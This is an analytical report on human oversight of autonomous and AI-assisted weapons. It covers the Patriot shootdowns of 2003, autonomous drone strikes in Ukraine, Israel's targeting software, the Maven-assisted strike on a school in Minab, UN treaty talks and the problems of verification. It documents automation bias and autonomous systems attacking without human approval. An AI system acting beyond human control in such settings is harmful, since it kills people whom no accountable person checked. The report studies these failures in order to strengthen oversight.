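Several other changes have different explanations. The autumn memorandum on counter-drone weapons cites slow approvals as the problem and mentions no rival. Hegseth's demand that suppliers accept any lawful use was about who decides how the military uses its software. The Senate's proposals came largely from unease about the administration's own changes, and would tighten the rules even though senators know about the same Chinese and Russian weapons as the Pentagon. The changes in wording in Britain and Germany did not depend on any announced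 change in a rival's rules.

The American changes that cite rivals point towards less human control, as the security dilemma predicts. But they are only statements about the future and an order to write a new policy, and the known approval rules for weapons have not changed since January 2023. The new directive will be a better test. The Pentagon will have to explain its reasons to Congress, and a shorter list of weapons needing senior review would be much stronger evidence of loosening than a forecast.

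## What recent wars show about human oversight in practice

The rules on autonomous weapons are based on the assumption that a person who can approve or stop an attack will know enough to use that power. The best-documented test of this assumption came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries with trained crews on duty shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

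### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

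The crew had little information that could have contradicted the symbol. The software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover models from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. Its transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not show in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

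The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

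According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, later led the Army's study of what went wrong.

On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or never knew, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, sent against a ballistic missile, hit an F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Human oversight failed as a safeguard because the officer did not know what his order would do.

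Central Command gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, that each report made the other operators more confident, and that the centre ordered the launch. Central Command said nobody would be punished, while Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Both may be true, since commanders can ignore a recommendation. Hawley's account seems the better guide to how the mistake happened, because Central Command did not explain in its summary how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile.

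The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. It shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one per 20,000 flights. Because there were so few missiles, those two aircraft accounted for 18 percent of its 11 engagements, the share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported. The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since it engaged all nine and none caused damage, but recommended giving operators more control.

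Hawley had warned about over-trust in automation in a 1992 paper. The Army nevertheless cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to have done well. After 2003 it taught crews to question the software's classifications, but Hawley found that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He argues that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", even if the crew has formal power to intervene.

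### Attacks without an operator in Ukraine

Ukrainian and Russian drones now routinely finish attacks after losing contact with their operators, but in most documented cases a person chose the target first. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses, and jamming had brought down two ordinary drones sent to attack them. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and Lipa then handed control to the software. The drone lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall.

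Lipa and his navigator made a real decision and had time to check it. But they attacked a building without seeing who was inside, and nobody could have stopped the drone if a civilian had approached the building in the last seconds.

No one has reliable figures for how many attacks end this way. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that reports suggest AI-guided drones are a small percentage of the millions used so far. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a purchase of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to half a percent of the about two million drones Ukraine made that year. That figure is old, and most of those 10,000 drones probably only helped a pilot. The Bumblebee alone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to its manufacturer.

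Attacks in which software chose the target are rarer. The best-documented deadly case is the July 2026 strike at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they say showed what the drone had learned to attack.

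If its intended targets included propane tanks, as reported, the drone may have looked for what its makers intended, and the deaths came largely from a human decision to attack petrol stations in a city. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that the drone missed the tanks and hit the wall of a neighbouring building. An operator watching the video might have seen the people nearby, but one willing to attack a petrol station might have gone ahead anyway.

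The findings still call for some caution because the reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and the evidence about the code comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed. Russia's official position is that people keep control of autonomous weapons, but there appears to be no public Russian account of who, if anyone, approves such attacks.

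Ukrainians mostly describe their drones as tools that a person directs, but accounts differ. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will let its deep-strike drones select their own targets any time soon. But *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites Nick Brown of Janes, who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto targets "as they find them". In other accounts, a person marks the Hornet's target over a satellite link. Crews may use the Hornet both ways, or Brown may have left out the person who confirms the target.

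Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until summer 2026, has been more open. He said that Ukraine had tested drones that select targets without a pilot in Russian-occupied Crimea, though it does not mass-produce them. In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA*, he says his greatest worry is that Russia will be first to build fully autonomous drones without communication links, so Ukraine must build them first and regulate afterwards. This reasoning is close to a textbook security dilemma, and it is better evidence of fear of a rival than a line in a doctrine because Fedorov ran the programme. But he was speaking as a politician out of office, and jamming would give Ukraine a reason to want such drones even if Russia had none.

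### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about software that recommends targets to people. The Israeli military has publicised one such system, Habsora, which mainly helps find buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the software produced 100 in a day.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group and at its peak had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An officer approved each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the target was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval".

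The officers also said that the army knew the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The army may not have attacked all of them, and the error rate may have changed whenever officers changed the score needed to mark someone. The figure also leaves out civilians killed alongside a correctly identified militant. Checking that a target is a man would catch very few misidentifications, because a civilian man with a suspicious phone record would pass.

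The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and check that it meets legal requirements. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a database that combines sources and a system that rates people could be the same software. The more serious disagreement is over whether officers checked the underlying intelligence.

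Both systems exist, and the military accepts that they help analysts find targets. It has not confirmed the reported figures of 20 seconds, 10 percent or 37,000. Several officers gave similar accounts that reflected badly on themselves, which makes the reporting credible, but no outsider has seen the records that would show how typical those accounts were. In December 2024 the New York Times separately reported an order from the start of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This supports what Abraham's sources said about permitted civilian deaths, but it doesn't show how long reviews took.

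### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan its air campaign against Iran in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) explains that Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and checking how they fitted an operation's aims. Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The process still included later reviews by analysts, lawyers and commanders. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

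The pace of 1,000 targets a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, because many people shared the work and started before the first strike. But officials said that the demand for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for final checks.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the compound and the two had separate entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a military facility, and staff fed the entry into Maven.

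The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials involved in it told reporters that Maven's output included the site among the recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff relied too much on the software, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

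The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm could also have caught the error, but none of them reviewed Minab, partly because planners did not involve them. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews were not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have identified the school.

The evidence shows that AI-enabled software was part of the process that led to the strike, but not that software decided to attack or that AI mistook the school for a base, an error that was already in the database. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The claim that over-reliance on Maven contributed to the deaths comes from unnamed officials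 describing an unpublished inquiry. They are well placed to know, but readers cannot check how much weight the inquiry gives to software compared with the old data or the staff cuts.

The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had put the wrong building on the target list and the databases meant to protect embassies still had the embassy's old address. Maven probably moved a bad entry towards an attack faster and made it look as though someone had checked it.

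In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It made the same finding about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding.

### A person in the loop

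Tomahawks fly to targets people have selected, and Maven is not a weapon. The Minab strike therefore seems not to have required senior review under Directive 3000.09, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. The Pentagon could truthfully say that a human was in the loop. The table compares what people could do in each case.

| Case | The person's part | Time to decide | What the person lacked |
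|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Decided to fire | About a minute | A transponder reply and the wider air picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Made the launchers ready | Very little | Knowledge that they would then fire automatically |
| Bumblebee at Borysivka | Confirmed the building | Enough to check a map | A view inside, and control at the end |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Chose the area beforehand | Not limited by the attack | Any view of who was there |
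| Gaza, as officers described it | Approved each name | About 20 seconds | Time to examine the evidence |
| Minab, 2026 | Approved the target in stages | Undisclosed | An up-to-date record of the site |

Time matters, as the earlier example of one operator with 40 targets suggests, but extra time helps only if people use it to look at new information. Someone who spent ten more minutes on the Minab database entry would have seen the same wrong label, but recent satellite images could have shown them a playground in that time. The Patriot crews had the same difficulty because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came through the system they were supposed to check.

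In experiments, people also rely on machine advice. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Those with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. In an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with none were slightly wary of it and those who knew most had a more balanced level of trust.

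Neither experiment tested soldiers in combat, so they cannot show how often officers in Gaza or Florida deferred to their software, but they make the accounts from both places more believable. They also suggest that shortening a course on a new targeting tool could do more harm than the lost hours alone would explain, because trainees may learn just enough to overrate the tool.

Long quiet periods make supervision even harder. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate Patriot described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect crews to supervise reliably in those conditions.

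Keeping a person in the loop is also supposed to ensure that someone is accountable. Small Wars Journal notes that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but that blame becomes unclear once software selects targets. The older cases suggest that accountability can be lacking even when a person makes the decision. Investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, Central Command punished nobody for shooting down the F/A-18, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab.

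### Can machines catch human mistakes?

People also make deadly mistakes that they could have avoided by trusting their software more. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack.

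After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags possible errors. Someone familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. This is the most direct evidence that software can correct this kind of error, but it is thin because it comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures for how many bad targets the tool catches or misses, or how many valid ones it wrongly flags. Targeting experts cited by NDTV suggest a simpler automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps. Since the school operated openly, such a check might well have cast doubt on the Minab target.

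An invented example shows why this could be useful. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a tool flags four of them along with 5 percent of the others. Analysts would have about 54 flagged targets to examine. At ten minutes each, that would take nine hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole list. But the tool would miss one wrong target, and staff may take the missing flag as proof that someone has checked it. Some of the staff planning the attack on Iran reportedly assumed that targets in Maven had already been checked, even before it had such a tool. The tool must also use separate information, because a check against the same outdated database will not catch the database's mistakes.

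The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine’s frontline* argues that requiring human approval of every interception in a mass drone attack can cause more military and civilian casualties than letting a supervised system fire within set rules. Hawley agrees that large missile attacks can overwhelm human operators, despite the Patriot failures he saw. He objects to using the same automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are in the air, where an extra minute of doubt would probably have saved the Tornado.

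## Attempts to agree limits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its 128 members include all seven states compared here.

### Why one state can block a text

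Most of the CCW's restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other subjects. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members need consensus to adopt a protocol or start negotiating one, meaning that no state formally objects. The same rule covers agendas and reports. The 2023 mandate for the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, quoted in a UN document (2025), required the group to do all its work by consensus.

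A state may block a protocol that it could refuse to join because a ban accepted by most countries could still affect it. Its allies might not want the banned weapons on their soil, and foreign companies might stop supplying parts. Blocking the talks early also spares the government years of explaining why it has not joined.

States can also use procedure to avoid the subject altogether. The *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says that some have refused to confirm the rules of procedure at past meetings and that organisers struggled to find anyone willing to chair the 2026 conference.

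Requiring consensus keeps the main producers of these weapons in the talks, and a treaty without them would leave most of the weapons unregulated. But it also makes progress very slow. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Members adopted a protocol in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

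### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report with elements for a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Neither country's rules contain such a requirement.

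The review conference, which takes place every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block the agenda.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty and complete them within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Negotiating the ban on cluster munitions took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008, but the states most opposed to it stayed out of the talks.

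The last session ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The members agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. An expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, Anews reports, so the result could be anything from a treaty to a political declaration.

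Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The members have made some progress by moving from listing what an instrument might contain to promising to write one, but Russia or any other member can still object to the finished text in 2028.

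### Where the seven states stand

More than 100 states at the conference wanted a new law, but Russia led the opposition. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia stalled deliberately, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States and Israel had also signalled that they would oppose binding rules, so Russia's tactics spared them from blocking the treaty talks themselves.

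The Guardian reported that Britain, South Korea and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. But the American broadcaster NPR, cited by IBTimes UK, counted Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Germany may have changed its position during the week, or it may have wanted talks to start soon without promising to accept a binding result.

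China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. China risked little by doing so while Russia was blocking the talks, and its own definition of an unacceptable weapon is very narrow.

Votes in the UN General Assembly show countries' positions more clearly because resolutions need only a majority, though they are not binding. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and China abstained. Britain, Germany and South Korea neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so they voted in favour unless they missed the vote. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a similar resolution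 in 2024, according to the UN, so the American and Israeli positions had hardened within a year.

In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a further resolution, this time calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom therefore each supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

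Two other votes on 1 December 2025 concerned military AI more widely. The United States, Russia and Israel were among five states that opposed a resolution whose main practical step was to arrange informal discussions in Geneva. These three and Britain also voted against a demand for human control over nuclear command systems. Britain and the United States had publicly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, so their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch such weapons.

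Governments also meet outside the UN at summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 countries endorsed the documents from each of the first two summits, in the Netherlands in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the final document, "Pathways to Action". The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not endorse it, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Britain, Germany and South Korea reportedly did.

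The REAIM documents are unenforceable and mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as obeying the law of war. The drop in support therefore probably reflects wider politics more than disagreement over their content. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose.

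| State | Binding rules, Geneva, November 2026 | Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Committee vote, October 2026 | Summit document, Spain, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| Russia | Opposed, and blocked the agenda | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| Israel | Opposed | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| China | Supportive or open | Abstained | Not against | Not endorsed |
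| South Korea | Preferred a non-binding text | Apparently for | Not against | Reportedly endorsed |
| Germany | Accounts conflict | Apparently for | Not against | Reportedly endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Preferred a non-binding text | Apparently for | Not against | Reportedly endorsed |

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

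China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). This was Xi's proposal rather than an agreement, and it did not mention weapons. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

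No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published Joe Biden and Xi's shared view that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

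Bessent's statements differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's Phalanx gun firing at a missile in automatic mode, which the US Navy has allowed for decades, so he can hardly have meant it literally. "Major military actions" is narrower, but neither government has defined it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An invasion ordered by a president would meet that condition even if thousands of drones then chose their own targets.

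On that last reading, the understanding covers only the decision to start an operation and leaves out almost everything in dispute about autonomous weapons. Once someone had ordered the operation, a drone searching for trucks, a sentry gun firing at an intruder and an uncrewed submarine attacking a ship could all act without further approval. The word "involved" is also weak, since people were involved in approving the strike on the school in Minab.

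Small incidents may be the most dangerous omission. If an uncrewed Chinese boat fired on an American one near Taiwan, the incident could lead to a major operation, though few people would call it one itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on machines' recommendations.

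TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The understanding could help if each side mainly fears that the other will delegate decisions to AI, because even a vague assurance may lower that fear. But a government that planned to do so would also have reason to give the same assurance. In Geneva that week, the American delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but declined to support a binding treaty.

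### Is existing law enough?

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Some delegations in Geneva argued that these rules are sufficient because they cover what an attack does, whatever technology carries it out. Sending a drone that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town is already illegal, while sending it against warships in an empty sea may be legal. A new ban could also outlaw a weapon that later proved to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

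But these rules do not specify how much a person must know or do before an attack. Russia can say that choosing an area is enough control, while a government that expects someone to examine every target can call that unlawful, and there is no agreed text to settle the dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also doubts that users can predict what some of these weapons will hit. A commander cannot properly weigh civilian harm without knowing roughly where and when the weapon will strike.

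The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. In their joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argue that states should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. States did this in 1995, when CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had used them widely, even though the law already prohibited unnecessary suffering. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while a drone that can attack despite jamming is extremely useful to them.

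Opponents of a treaty also argue that it would restrain only the states that obey it. If Russia is willing to send drones against petrol stations in a city, which the law already forbids in most circumstances, another prohibition is unlikely to stop it. The objection is serious, but it applies to every law of war. Members of a treaty could still refuse to sell the weapons or their parts, which would make them harder for other states and armed groups to get. Nvidia computers easily reach Russia despite export controls, so a treaty would probably slow the spread of these weapons rather than prevent it.

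A treaty banning weapons that no one can use lawfully would mostly repeat existing law, but a ban on machines that select people as targets would be new. Stop Killer Robots (2026) complains that the expert group was not discussing such a ban. The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons already covers only those that fire at objects, which suggests that officials there also distinguish between targeting people and targeting objects. South Korea would find a ban on targeting people harder to accept if it wanted its border guns to fire by themselves.

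Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with the cluster munitions treaty, and Stop Killer Robots says the choice of forum matters less than starting. Of the seven states, only Britain and Germany have joined the cluster munitions treaty or the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Several European countries have recently decided to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main producers might still shame them into some restraint, but it would do little to reassure states that fear each other.

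### Why checking is so hard

Arms control inspectors usually look for something physical. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. Independent experts could repeat such measurements and agree on the result, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

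An inspector who opens a drone might find a camera, a radio and a computer that can recognise vehicles. Depending on a setting, the drone either sends the operator a picture and waits for approval or attacks as soon as the software finds a match. The parts are the same in both cases, so the inspector learns only that the drone could probably do either. A missing radio would reveal more, as it did with Russia's V2U, but it would not show whether the drone chooses its own targets.

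Inspecting the software would help more. The owner could declare an approved version, and inspectors could compute a short digital fingerprint of the code in each drone to check that it matched. But inspectors would first have to study the approved version, which would show a rival how to fool or jam the drone. The owner could also load different software after they left. Even if the owner did not cheat, inspection might not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz find that methods for working out what a neural network has learned are not yet good enough to convince all experts.

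Fleet size is a smaller problem. If 1 percent of a very large fleet ran forbidden software, inspectors checking *n* drones at random would miss every drone running it with probability 0.99ⁿ. About 300 checks would bring that probability below 5 percent, whether the fleet had 100,000 drones or a million. But this works only if the owner shows inspectors the whole fleet and cannot change the software between inspections.

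Drone logs could record the image an operator saw, when the operator approved the attack and what the drone did next. An investigator could see whether the operator had spent two seconds or 30 on a target. Logs would be most useful inside a country, where courts, commanders and legislators can demand them. A rival has less reason to trust them because the country that wrote them could forge them. Sending a cryptographic fingerprint of each log to a neutral body straight after an attack would make later changes detectable, but it would not prove that the original log was true or that the army had logged every attack.

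Small attack drones also destroy their own records when they explode. They could transmit the records beforehand, but jamming often cuts the link just before impact, the period investigators most need to examine. Even a complete log shows only that a button was pressed, not what the operator was thinking or whether a simple program pressed it instead.

**Limits on targets and areas** avoid some of these difficulties because they concern what a weapon attacks rather than what its operator does. States could agree that autonomous weapons may attack only radars, missiles or warships, or may operate only where there are no civilians. Outsiders can sometimes check this from the results. If a drone without a radio hits a minibus 50 kilometres from the front, other states have reason to ask its owner for an explanation. Wreckage can provide further evidence, as the unencrypted computer from the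 Zaporizhzhia strike did.

But this evidence appears only after an attack, and a state can encrypt the next drone's computer or blame a malfunction. An army can add a new type of target by loading a new file. A limit on the area where a drone may attack works only if the drone can determine its position, which is hard when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. A weapon restricted to attacking vehicles will still kill the people inside them.

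**Confidence-building measures** require less of states than limits on weapons do. They are meant to reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation. States could publish their rules on human control, warn each other of large tests or compare testing methods. In September 2026 the United States proposed a notification mechanism to China as part of a new dialogue on AI. The two countries' navies could also agree on how uncrewed vessels should behave near each other's ships, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea.

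Governments could start most of these measures quickly because they don't require inspectors to look inside a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn want medium-sized powers to lead the work while Washington and Beijing are less interested. But published rules can differ from secret ones, and voluntary exchanges tend to stop when relations get worse. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a US–China hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline could also be too slow, since a fight between two groups of autonomous boats could end before anyone answered.
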